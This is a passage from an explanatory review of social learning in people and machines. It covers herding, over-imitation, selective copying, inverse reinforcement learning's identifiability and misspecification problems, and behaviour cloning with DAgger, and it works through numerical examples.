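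Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) found the same pattern in simulations and then tested 699 people online. Participants chose among three slot machines for 70 rounds. Of the participants, 126 played alone and 573 played in groups of up to 27. People in groups saw how many members had chosen each machine, but not what those members had won. From round 41, without warning, one of the poor machines became the best. The researchers made the task harder by bringing the machines' average payoffs closer together.

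In the easiest version, larger groups did better than smaller ones after the change. In the intermediate version, groups outperformed solitary players from round 9 until the change, then did worse than them in rounds 42 to 45. Larger groups also adapted less well than smaller ones in this version. The estimated values of θ fit this difference, averaging 1.65 in the easiest version and 3.0 in the intermediate one. Being in a larger group also led people to put more weight on social information.

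Toyokawa and colleagues conclude that herding is most likely in large groups facing difficult tasks, but the support for this comes mostly from the intermediate version. In the hardest version, the average θ was 2.7, but group size made almost no visible difference. When the researchers simulated that version with values estimated from participants, large groups beat small ones in 50.8 per cent of runs after the change. One reason may be that about 35 per cent of group members in the hardest version chose nearly at random or avoided popular machines, compared with about 20 per cent in the other two versions. Such people make a herd less likely but make the group less accurate.

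No group herded onto a machine without regard to its quality. People gave social information an average weight of only about 0.3. Earlier experiments also found that people rely on others less than would be best, but this caution helps in a changing environment.

In an article for a general audience, Toyokawa (2019) suggests paying attention to minority opinions, dividing large groups into smaller ones and breaking difficult tasks into easy steps. The comparison of group sizes gives some support to dividing large groups, but the experiment did not test any of the three suggestions directly. The model in *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* supports paying attention to minority opinions. In this model, people do better by listening more to those with original opinions, because a diverse set of opinions contains more information.

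### Copying steps that do nothing

Children who watch someone open a puzzle box often copy every step, including ones that plainly don't help open it. Researchers call this over-imitation. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* defines it as copying so faithful that it makes the learner less efficient. Studies have not found it in chimpanzees or orangutans, and in humans it increases with age.

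People might copy useless steps to please an experimenter. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a member of the public approached, someone posing as another visitor took a reward from the box using both necessary and unnecessary actions. Most of the children and most of the adults who watched copied all the unnecessary ones. They did not know they were in an experiment, and nobody had offered to show them anything.

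Another explanation is that learners mistake useless actions for causes. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study by Frick and colleagues in which children copied a useless action less often when the demonstrator used a different tool for it. This fits, since an action done with the same tool is easier to mistake for part of the method. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* suggests that social motives affect copying later. Children imitated helpful and unhelpful people equally at first, and preferred the helpful ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task.

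Culture also matters, though the evidence is mixed. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* reports that San children in southern Africa over-imitated as often as children in Brisbane. Aka forager children over-imitated much less than the children of Ngandu farmers, but were still more likely than not to perform the useless actions.

Over-imitation can be sensible when causes are hidden. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give the example of processing corn into masa dough, a tradition that some Indigenous American cultures hand down without explaining its nutritional benefits. A cook who dropped the steps with no obvious purpose would save some work but lose the benefits. Suppose an unexplained step takes 1 unit of effort, and skipping it would lose benefits worth 50 units if it mattered. The learner should then copy it unless the chance that it matters is below 2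 per cent.

This reasoning is weaker when the learner can see how the box works or can safely repeat the task. The learner can then leave out a step and see what happens. People do this to some extent. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, participants performed 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box, 40 per cent on their second and 38 per cent on their third. That is a drop of only 8 percentage points, which suggests that experience alone removes useless steps slowly.

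### Choosing whom to copy

A learner can avoid many bad demonstrations by being selective. *The Role of Intelligence in Social Learning* lists four well-studied kinds of rule, based on how many people choose an option, how well a demonstrator has recently done, how confident people are, and prestige. Other animals use similar rules. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite studies in which sticklebacks copied fish that found more food and chimpanzees copied older and higher-ranking individuals.

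All these rules rely on a visible sign of a good demonstrator, and each can mislead the copier when that sign doesn't match the demonstrator's skill. Members of a majority may just be copying one another. Prestige may come from something unrelated to the task, and children sometimes copy an adult over another child who knows more.

Copying the most successful person can mislead when that person was only lucky. Suppose option A pays 5 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, while option B pays 1 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. B is better on average, at 0.9 compared with 0.5. If ten people try A once and ten others try B once, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one person who chose A wins 5, and a learner who copies the person with the highest payoff will then choose A. Averaging each person's results over many choices would correct this.

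### Learning which signs to trust

People could be born with such rules, or they could learn from experience which ones work. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn them in the same way that they learn the value of anything else. Each option has features, such as its colour or the proportion of other people who chose it. The learner multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the results to get the option's value. After receiving a reward R, it updates each weight:

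w ← w + α × [R − Q(a)] × x

Suppose all weights start at 0, the learning rate α is 0.5, and 80 per cent of other people choose A. The learner tries A and receives a reward of 1. The weight for A rises to 0.5, and the weight for other people's choices rises to 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The learner then sees 80 per cent of people choose C over D, both of which are new to it. It values C at 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and D at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it leans towards the majority's choice before trying either option. If it tries C and C gives no reward, the weight for other people's choices falls to 0.27. This learner changes how much it trusts other people's choices in general, whereas value shaping would have changed only the values of particular options.

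Schultner and colleagues tested the idea in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants made 50 choices between two options, one of which paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. They also saw computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 other people. For some participants, most of these choices were for the better option, and for the rest, most were for the worse one. Everyone then faced two new options that paid off equally often. On their first choice between these, 92 per cent of the people who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen an unreliable one.

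The second experiment found the same pattern when participants saw other people's average payoffs instead of their choices. In the third, participants saw both, but only one predicted reward, and they learned to rely on that one. In the fourth, which used four options, 73 per cent of participants followed the majority after experience with a reliable one, compared with 14 per cent after experience with an unreliable one. In the fifth, participants switched to a different task. They estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Those who had seen a reliable majority adjusted their estimates more, with a median influence score of 0.36 compared with 0.27.

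The sixth experiment tested whether people learn about social and non-social features in the same way. If they do, the two should compete, so that people learn less about one feature when the other also predicts the reward. Participants learned about one pair of colours while seeing reliable choices by other people, and about another pair without social information. When they later chose between the two good colours, they preferred the one they had learned about without social information, which suggests that seeing other people's choices had reduced what they learned about the other colour. A learner with a reliable guide may therefore be poorly prepared to choose without it, as the model-free biaser was in Keßler and colleagues' maze.

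The new model fitted people's choices better than fixed copying rules or value shaping with an agreement rule, but most of the experiments suited it. They gave people new options alongside a familiar kind of social information, and the model is built to apply what people have learned about such information to new options.

Schultner and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 learners that started with no trust in anyone. When the environment changed often, the learners came to rely less on others' choices and more on their own current payoffs. When a bad choice could be fatal, they relied more on others' choices. When an option's reward fell as more learners chose it, they gave less weight to every kind of social information. Evolutionary theories predict much the same rules, but these learners acquired them within a lifetime.

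This protection depends on feedback, so a learner cannot learn whom to trust in this way if it never finds out how its choices turned out, or finds out only after years. Schultner and colleagues note that their model uses only visible features, and they suggest combining it with inverse reinforcement learning to cover cases where people infer each other's preferences or beliefs.

### Copying someone who wants the same things

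A highly skilled demonstrator can still be a bad model if its goals differ from the copier's. A copier that chooses whom to copy by their success will miss this difference if it judges each demonstrator's success by that demonstrator's own goals. In the gem experiment described earlier, both agents were equally skilled, and most participants followed the one that shared their preferences.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues also tested whether this trust extends to new situations. When participants faced gems of unknown value, 50 of 72 followed the agent that had shared their preferences, and 55 did so on the next round. Another 78 people watched two new agents, each of which made the same choices as one of the original two, and then chose between unfamiliar gems with only the new agents to follow. On the first round, 52 of them followed the new agent that had made the same choices as the original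 agent that shared their preferences. On the second round only 41 did, which is close to chance. The researchers suggest that some people wanted to find out what the other gem was worth.

With this strategy, the learner infers only enough about each demonstrator's preferences to decide whom to follow, then copies without knowing what the new gems are worth. The evidence for it has weaknesses, because 53 of the 150 participants mentioned choosing at random in their written comments. Participants might also have thought that one agent was less competent, despite instructions that the agents were equally capable.

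Preferring to copy similar people also has limits for a population. *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the accuracy of shared knowledge reaches a ceiling as copying spreads. Selection can continue to favour copying after that point.

### When to stop following

A learner can also protect itself by leaving the demonstrator and exploring alone. Suganuma, Naito and colleagues (2025), in *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task*, studied how people time this decision. They had 185 students play a game with 30 options over 100 rounds. For the first 15 rounds, participants watched a demonstrator with 15 more rounds of experience and received whatever it earned. They could then start choosing for themselves at any point up to round 60, but could not go back.

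At least half the participants left as soon as they could. Participants stayed longer if they had seen only the demonstrator's rewards, not its choices, since they had learned how much they could earn but not how to earn it. After leaving, participants performed better the more they had been able to see, but they generally failed to make the best use of what they had seen. Leaving early is a reasonable precaution against a demonstrator who is still learning, but it works only if the learner remembers and uses what the demonstrator has already found.

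### Escaping a bad habit

Learners can also mislead themselves. Suppose someone falls ill after eating a red spotted mushroom and decides to avoid all spotted mushrooms. If brown spotted ones are safe, this person will never find out, because the rule prevents them from trying any. Psychologists call such a rule a learning trap. It discourages the exploration that would reveal a better rule.

A demonstrator can provide the missing evidence by eating a brown spotted mushroom. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025), in *How does social learning affect trapped learners?*, expected trapped learners to benefit through a selective form of value shaping, raising their values for a partner's choices and so discovering the best rule. People who could watch a partner were more likely to escape than people who learned alone, but most remained trapped.

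Learners who correctly worked out the partner's rule almost always adopted it, so trust was not the main obstacle. The others had seen the better choices but didn't understand the rule behind them. For example, someone who sees a friend eat one brown spotted mushroom might decide that this kind is safe but still avoid every other spotted one. To escape the trap, they have to realize that colour matters. Budiono and colleagues therefore recommend helping trapped learners understand how other people decide, since showing them different choices is often not enough.

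## When does inferring a reward mislead?

A learner that infers the reasons behind a choice can do better than one that copies the choice, but it may infer the wrong reasons. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and the learner's assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses may be false.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Some of this ambiguity is easy to remove. If the learner assumes only that the behaviour is optimal, a reward of 0 everywhere fits any behaviour. But under the softmax rule, a demonstrator with nothing to gain would pick each option equally often, so picking A 80 per cent of the time is evidence against a reward of 0 everywhere.

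The size of the rewards is harder to determine. Doubling every reward and halving the inverse temperature leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a person with strong preferences can look just like one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of ambiguity superficial because it does not affect which policy is best. That is true for one person, but someone with a spare concert ticket could not use the inferred rewards to tell which of two friends would enjoy it more.

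Potential-based rewards cause more trouble because they do not change the demonstrator's behaviour, so an observer cannot detect them. Suppose a demonstrator stands at a fork where the left path leads to a café and the right path to a library. She has a discount factor of 0.9 and an inverse temperature of 0.2, and takes the left path 86 per cent of the time. Perhaps being in the café gives her a reward of 10, which is worth 9 at the fork. Or perhaps walking along the left path gives her a reward of 9 and she does not care about the café. The two explanations differ by a potential of 10 for the café and predict the same behaviour.

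The two rewards predict different behaviour if someone swaps the café and the library. A learner that has inferred a reward for reaching the café will go right, while one that has inferred a reward for taking the left path will still go left.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much the reward can vary in general and still fit the behaviour. If the demonstrator follows a version of the softmax rule, an observer can choose any value for each state and find a reward function that fits both those values and the behaviour. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, there are 400 rewards to infer. The demonstrator's policy provides only 300 independent constraints, because the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. That leaves 100 free numbers, one for each square.

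### What more environments can settle

Watching the demonstrator after the swap would distinguish the two explanations, as would watching a second person with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. If the reward came from the café, it would be worth only 5 to this person at the fork, so they would go left 73 per cent of the time. If it came from the path, they would still go left 86 per cent of the time.

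Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The result requires demonstrators who sometimes take the worse path. If both people always took the better one, they would go left every time under either explanation, and their different discount factors would not help an observer tell the explanations apart. The environments or discount factors must also differ enough for the effect to be measurable. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the café explanation predicts 85.8 and 85.6 per cent, so an observer would need to see very many choices to notice the difference.

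*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three demonstrators in different environments. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another result from 2022 shows that suitably varied environments can guarantee that a reward transfers to new environments even if part of it remains unknown.

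Demonstrations are often expensive, so it helps to choose carefully where to collect them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics laboratory, which can easily change the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The paper's learner first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations in the environments predicted to reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. It still could not learn the rewards of places the demonstrator could never reach.

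All these results assume that the demonstrator pursues her reward sensibly in every environment.

### Opposite goals, identical choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the reward. Suppose a demonstrator chooses A over B every time:

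| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lowest reward |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Picks A whatever the rewards are |

All three explanations predict the behaviour perfectly, but they imply different actions for someone who wants to help the demonstrator. A helper who accepts the first should give her A, and one who accepts the second should give her B. Under the third, it makes no difference which she gets.

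Observing the person in more environments cannot distinguish the first two explanations, because someone who always acts as badly as possible under the reward −R acts as well as possible under R in every environment.

The ten choices used earlier, eight of A and two of B, show how much the usual inference depends on its assumptions. With an inverse temperature of 1, they gave odds of about 403 to 1 that A is the rewarded option. An inverse temperature of −1 describes a person who tends to pick the worse option. If the learner considers −1 as likely as 1, the same ten choices give exactly even odds. If it gives −1 a probability of 1 per cent, the odds are about 79 to 1, and no number of further choices can raise them above 99 to 1, because the learner can never be more confident about which option is good than it initially was that people choose what is good for them.

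A helper cannot eliminate the risk by acting cautiously. If rewards range from −1 to 1, giving the demonstrator the wrong option can reduce her reward by 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst expected loss to 1, and no other policy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that in longer tasks, too, every policy risks at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not help

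Scientists often handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The fixed-rule explanation is almost exactly that program, with a reward of 0 added. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward also turns a sensible explanation into its opposite while hardly changing the program's length.

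They also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the fixed rule, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The true explanation would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

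This part of the argument is a conjecture. There is also no agreed way to choose the programming language, and the true explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. But the case of the two minus signs does not depend on the conjecture. In any ordinary language, a reward and its opposite are about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity gives a helper almost no reason to choose one over the other.

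### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot learn these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

In the two-choice case, an observer could rule out the anti-rational explanation by assuming that people usually choose what they prefer once they know what each option brings. To test the fixed rule, the observer could swap the contents of A and B. Someone who always picks A will still pick A, while someone who wants what was in A will switch to B. A more elaborate rule, such as "take whichever box holds the apple", would produce the same switch, so the observer must also assume that such flexible behaviour has a purpose.

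Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that opposite rewards can lead to the same action when paired with different beliefs. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and trust the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Her behaviour in a hand where she had seen Bob's cards would reveal which she wants, but only to an observer who assumes that she then acts on her wishes.

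Ordinary IRL already makes this kind of assumption when it uses the softmax rule with a positive inverse temperature. This seems reasonable, since few people consistently pursue the opposite of what they want. In practice, the greater danger is a demonstrator who is mostly sensible but makes mistakes that the learner's theory does not account for.

### When the theory of the demonstrator is wrong

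The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose a commuter would be better off on the new road but out of habit takes the old one on seven trips out of ten. At an inverse temperature of 1, a learner that uses the softmax rule will infer that the old road is worth ln(7/3), or about 0.85, more to her than the new one, and it will become more certain of this as it watches more trips.

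Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, showed that repeated mistakes can mislead IRL in this way. They addressed the problem by inferring a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. They also modelled hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a common form, a reward after d days is worth its full value divided by 1 + d.

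Suppose someone values a takeaway at 6 and a home-cooked meal at 10, and divides each value by one plus the delay in days. If they can have the takeaway today or the meal tomorrow, they compare 6 with 10/2 = 5 and order the takeaway. If the takeaway is seven days away and the meal eight, they compare 6/8 = 0.75 with 10/9 = 1.11 and plan to cook. No constant daily discount factor explains both choices, because the first requires a factor below 0.6 and the second requires one above 0.6. A learner that assumes constant discounting therefore has to treat one of the choices as a mistake, while a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting can explain both with the same preferences.

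A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator had. If someone orders tea because the coffee has run out, a learner that thinks coffee was available will infer a preference for tea. Or it can be wrong about how many kinds of people it is watching. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis on automated driving, Koev (2026) describes a learner that fits one reward to a mixture of drivers who give way and drivers who push ahead. The learner may end up with an arbitrary average of the two styles, or it may settle on one of them for no good reason.

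### How far can a small error spread?

Every theory of human behaviour is slightly wrong, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that small errors in the theory can cause large errors in the inferred reward. They compare two rewards by how they rank all possible policies, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking. Even the smallest error in the assumed discount factor or transition model can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as very large.

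For example, suppose the true discount factor of the demonstrator at the fork is 0.92 and the café gives her a reward of 10, so the left path is worth 9.2 to her. If the learner assumes a factor of 0.9, it can explain her behaviour with a reward of 909.2 for the path and −1,000 for the café, because 909.2 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 9.2. With the correct factor, these rewards make the left path worth 909.2 − 920 = −10.8, so a planner that uses them will avoid the path she prefers.

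This disaster requires two huge rewards that almost cancel out. If the learner considers only café rewards between −10 and 10, the same mistake about the discount factor changes the value of the path by at most 0.2. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward.

They also proved that a small change in behaviour can correspond to a nearly opposite reward. At an inverse temperature of 1, a person who values A at 0.01 more than B picks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks A 49.75 per cent. An observer could easily confuse the two. The distance measure treats their rewards as complete opposites because it ignores the size of rewards, although neither person would lose much by getting the wrong option.

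Some errors are harmless. If the learner assumes the wrong inverse temperature, it misjudges the size of the rewards but still ranks policies correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too found that a tiny error can have an unlimited effect, but their example needs a demonstrator whose biases happen to fall on exactly the actions the learner observes. Under a further condition, they proved that

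expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the model of the demonstrator

The constant c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over others. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that once raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive. For example, raising the value of chocolate should not make someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

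They then tested simulated demonstrators who underestimated the randomness of their environment or cared too much about immediate rewards. In each case, small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed skilful flying could infer the wrong position for the pad. Its estimate improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players.

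These tests were relatively easy because the learner had to infer only one number, such as the position of the pad or the value of a goal. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that produced the café disaster. Skalse and Abate criticize this assumption and object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close by that measure but lead to opposite choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the objection in a longer treatment.

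The two sets of results are compatible, because considering only a few plausible rewards can give a learner considerable protection against small errors, whereas a learner that allows any reward has none. Villin and colleagues' guarantees fit this pattern, since they apply to rewards that are weighted sums of known features with bounded weights. Under these limits, a mistaken model of the demonstrator adds an error proportional to how far she falls short of the best behaviour.

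### Can a learner discover the biases for itself?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to improve a theory of the demonstrator. Researchers can add known biases by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or a learner can try to discover the biases from data. Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in 2019, using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that discovering biases from data is difficult without prior knowledge.

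Armstrong and Mindermann explain why some prior knowledge is necessary and mention two assumptions that researchers have used. One is that the demonstrator is close to noisily rational, so the learner starts from the softmax rule and adjusts it to fit what it sees. The other is that the learner can first study how the demonstrator plans in tasks where it already knows her rewards.

For example, suppose the learner knows that a demonstrator values a nearby prize at 10 and a distant one at 15, but sees her take the nearby one 70 per cent of the time. At an inverse temperature of 1, her choices fit a preference for nearness worth 5.85. In a new task, she takes a nearby prize and a distant one equally often. The learner concludes that she values the distant prize 5.85 more, whereas a learner without the earlier information would conclude that she values the two equally. The first conclusion is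 right only if her preference for nearness is the same in both tasks.

Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that an irrational demonstrator can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one, if the learner knows what kind of irrationality to expect.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a different departure from rationality, in which the demonstrator is still finding out what she likes. In the paper's example, a user of a film recommendation service tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The observer sees her choices but not how much she enjoys each film.

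What the observer can learn depends on how the demonstrator improves. If the observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out which option is best, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much better that option is. Once she watches only thrillers, for example, her choices do not show whether she likes them slightly more than comedies or far more. The successful method in this case is to assume that only her latest choice has any reward, which leads to the same choice as copying her.

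The observer can learn more if the demonstrator follows the softmax rule and her estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. The observer then finds the rewards that would produce the overall proportions of her choices, and her early mistakes count for less as the record grows. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a type of learning and do not try to discover a demonstrator's biases from data.

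### Reasons the demonstrator never had

A demonstrator may also be copying someone else. The friend who pours boiling water into a skillet, for example, may be copying her teacher. If so, she is following a fixed rule, in Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, and an observer who uses IRL wrongly attributes a planner and a reward to her.

The mistake grows when many people copy the same source. Suppose an observer sees ten bakers pour the water, and each baker multiplies by e (about 2.72) the odds that pouring it improves the bread. If the bakers decided independently, the odds after ten are about 22,000 to 1. If nine copied the tenth, those nine add no information, and the odds should be only 2.72 to 1.

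Vélez, Wu and Cushman call it rationalization when an observer attributes beliefs and plans to a demonstrator who had none. They accept that the result is a fiction but defend it as a source of ideas to test. An observer who looks for the reason behind a technique that bakers follow out of habit may discover something none of the bakers knew.

They also discuss a medieval charm for curing rabid dogs. The healer wrote ritual words on a buttered slice of barley bread and fed it to the dog. The instructions allowed other bread if barley was not available, perhaps because people thought the cure depended on the words. This theory made the practice more flexible but did not make the charm work. A made-up reason is therefore useful mainly to someone who tests it, for instance by baking one loaf with steam and one without.

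The usefulness of an inferred reward also depends on the observer's goal. A theory about steam can improve the observer's bread even if the friend never thought of it. But if the observer is trying to learn what the friend wants, the same theory is a mistake, and buying her a steam oven might waste money.

### Copied mistakes and inferred goals

The commuter with two roads shows how the errors of copying and inference differ. Suppose first that she takes the worse road by mistake on three trips out of ten. A learner that reproduces her policy takes it equally often. A learner that infers her reward under the softmax rule concludes that the other road is better, and if it then always picks the best option, it never takes the worse road.

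If habit leads the demonstrator to take the worse road on seven trips out of ten, the copier does the same. The IRL learner infers that the worse road is her goal and takes it every time. If a landslide blocks the usual way onto that road, an IRL learner with a map will find another way onto it.

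## What happens when machines are trained by copying or by inferring a reward?

The copier that takes the commuter's worse road as often as she does is an example of behaviour cloning. Engineers record the states a demonstrator encounters and the actions she takes, then fit a policy that predicts the action from the state. They usually look for the policy with the lowest log loss:

loss = Σ ln[1 / π(a | s)], summed over all the recorded steps.

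A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

Cloning is easy to use because it needs no reward, no transition model and no practice in the environment. But without reward, a cloner lacks the feedback that corrects a value shaper's mistakes. In the earlier example, the value shaper's mistaken preference for option A faded because A never produced a reward, whereas a cloner keeps choosing A as often as the demonstrator did. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe the cloner's aim as matching the demonstrator's performance on a reward that the cloner never observes.

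### How small errors compound

A cloner also learns only about the states in the recordings. A careful driver rarely drifts towards the verge, so her recordings contain few examples of steering back. If the learner drifts a little, it reaches states where it has had less training, and its next mistake may take it further off course. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

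To see why, suppose a task lasts T steps and the loss at each step is at most 1. In the states the demonstrator visits, the learner picks a different action than the demonstrator would with average probability ε.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is on a path the demonstrator could have taken. Its chance of making that first mistake at a given step is therefore at most its error rate for that step.
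2. After the mistake, the recordings guarantee nothing, so the learner may lose 1 on every remaining step.
3. If the errors are spread evenly over the task, the expected loss is at most ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2.
4. If all the errors come at the first step, the error rate there can be as high as Tε. All T steps are then at risk, so the loss can reach T × Tε = T²ε.

The learner's total cost is therefore at most the demonstrator's cost plus T²ε. Some tasks come close to this limit. Suppose the learner has an error rate of 0.001 per step and never recovers from a mistake. Its average added cost is 0.055 over 10 steps and 4.9 over 100 steps, about 90 times as much for a task ten times as long. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

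### Asking the demonstrator again

One remedy is to show the learner how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what she would do in each of those states.
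4. Add her answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

If the learner drifts towards the verge, the next round of data includes the demonstrator's advice on steering back. Apart from a small constant, the extra cost is now at most u × T × ε, where ε is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 3, the limit is 0.3, compared with 10 for cloning. On a cliff road, where one wrong turn ruins the rest of the journey, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

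Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the track floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering. Training the cloner on more laps did not make it fall off less often, because the laps were very similar and showed few recoveries. With DAgger, which used about 1,000 examples per round of training, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations did not cover being stuck against one. The cloned player often ended up in that position.

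The gain was smaller in a test of reading handwritten words, where the program used its guess for each letter to help with the next. The program identified 83.6 per cent of letters correctly when trained by cloning and 85.5 per cent when trained with DAgger. A wrong guess affects only a small part of the input for the next letter, so errors are less likely to compound.

DAgger requires a demonstrator to be available throughout training and to say what she would do in situations she might never get into herself.

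### When cloning can avoid the penalty

Foster and colleagues revised the standard account of cloning in 2024. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state, they proved that a cloner trained with the log loss falls short of her total reward by at most

8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward possible in one run, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task does not appear. With 1,000 possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a total reward of at most 1, the shortfall is at most 0.085 with 95 per cent confidence, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall can grow in proportion to length, but not to its square.

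Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct for a given error rate, but an average error rate doesn't determine how many runs contain a mistake. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean that one run in 1,000 is wrong at every step, or that one run in ten contains a single mistake. The older analysis has to allow for the second case, in which far more runs go wrong. Foster and colleagues instead show that the demonstrations limit the proportion of runs that contain any mistake at all. They can do this because the log loss, added up over a run, measures how probable the policy makes the whole run.

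The proof also uses the fact that the learner and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the proportion of runs with a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. The learner can lose at most R on a run where it makes a mistake, however badly it behaves afterwards.

The result depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
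| One of the learner's possible policies is the demonstrator's own | The quadratic penalty can return |
| The policy uses the same parameters at every step | The shortfall gains another factor of T |
| The total reward for a run has a fixed limit | The shortfall grows with that limit |
| The demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state | The shortfall shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added, and the number needed can grow with the square of length |

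The kart probably failed the first condition. Its controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and such a function is unlikely to reproduce a human's driving exactly.

Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, no method of querying the demonstrator can improve on cloning in every task. They still expect queries to help in some cases, such as when the demonstrator's first move is very hard to imitate but the correction for getting it wrong is easy to learn.

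In the experiments, the learner's neural network had the same design as the demonstrator's, so the first condition held. The cloner's shortfall did not rise significantly with task length in simulated walking or in the video game Beamrider. It did rise when the learner had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer series require a more complicated policy, so length can still make cloning harder even if errors do not compound.

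### Matching the whole course of behaviour

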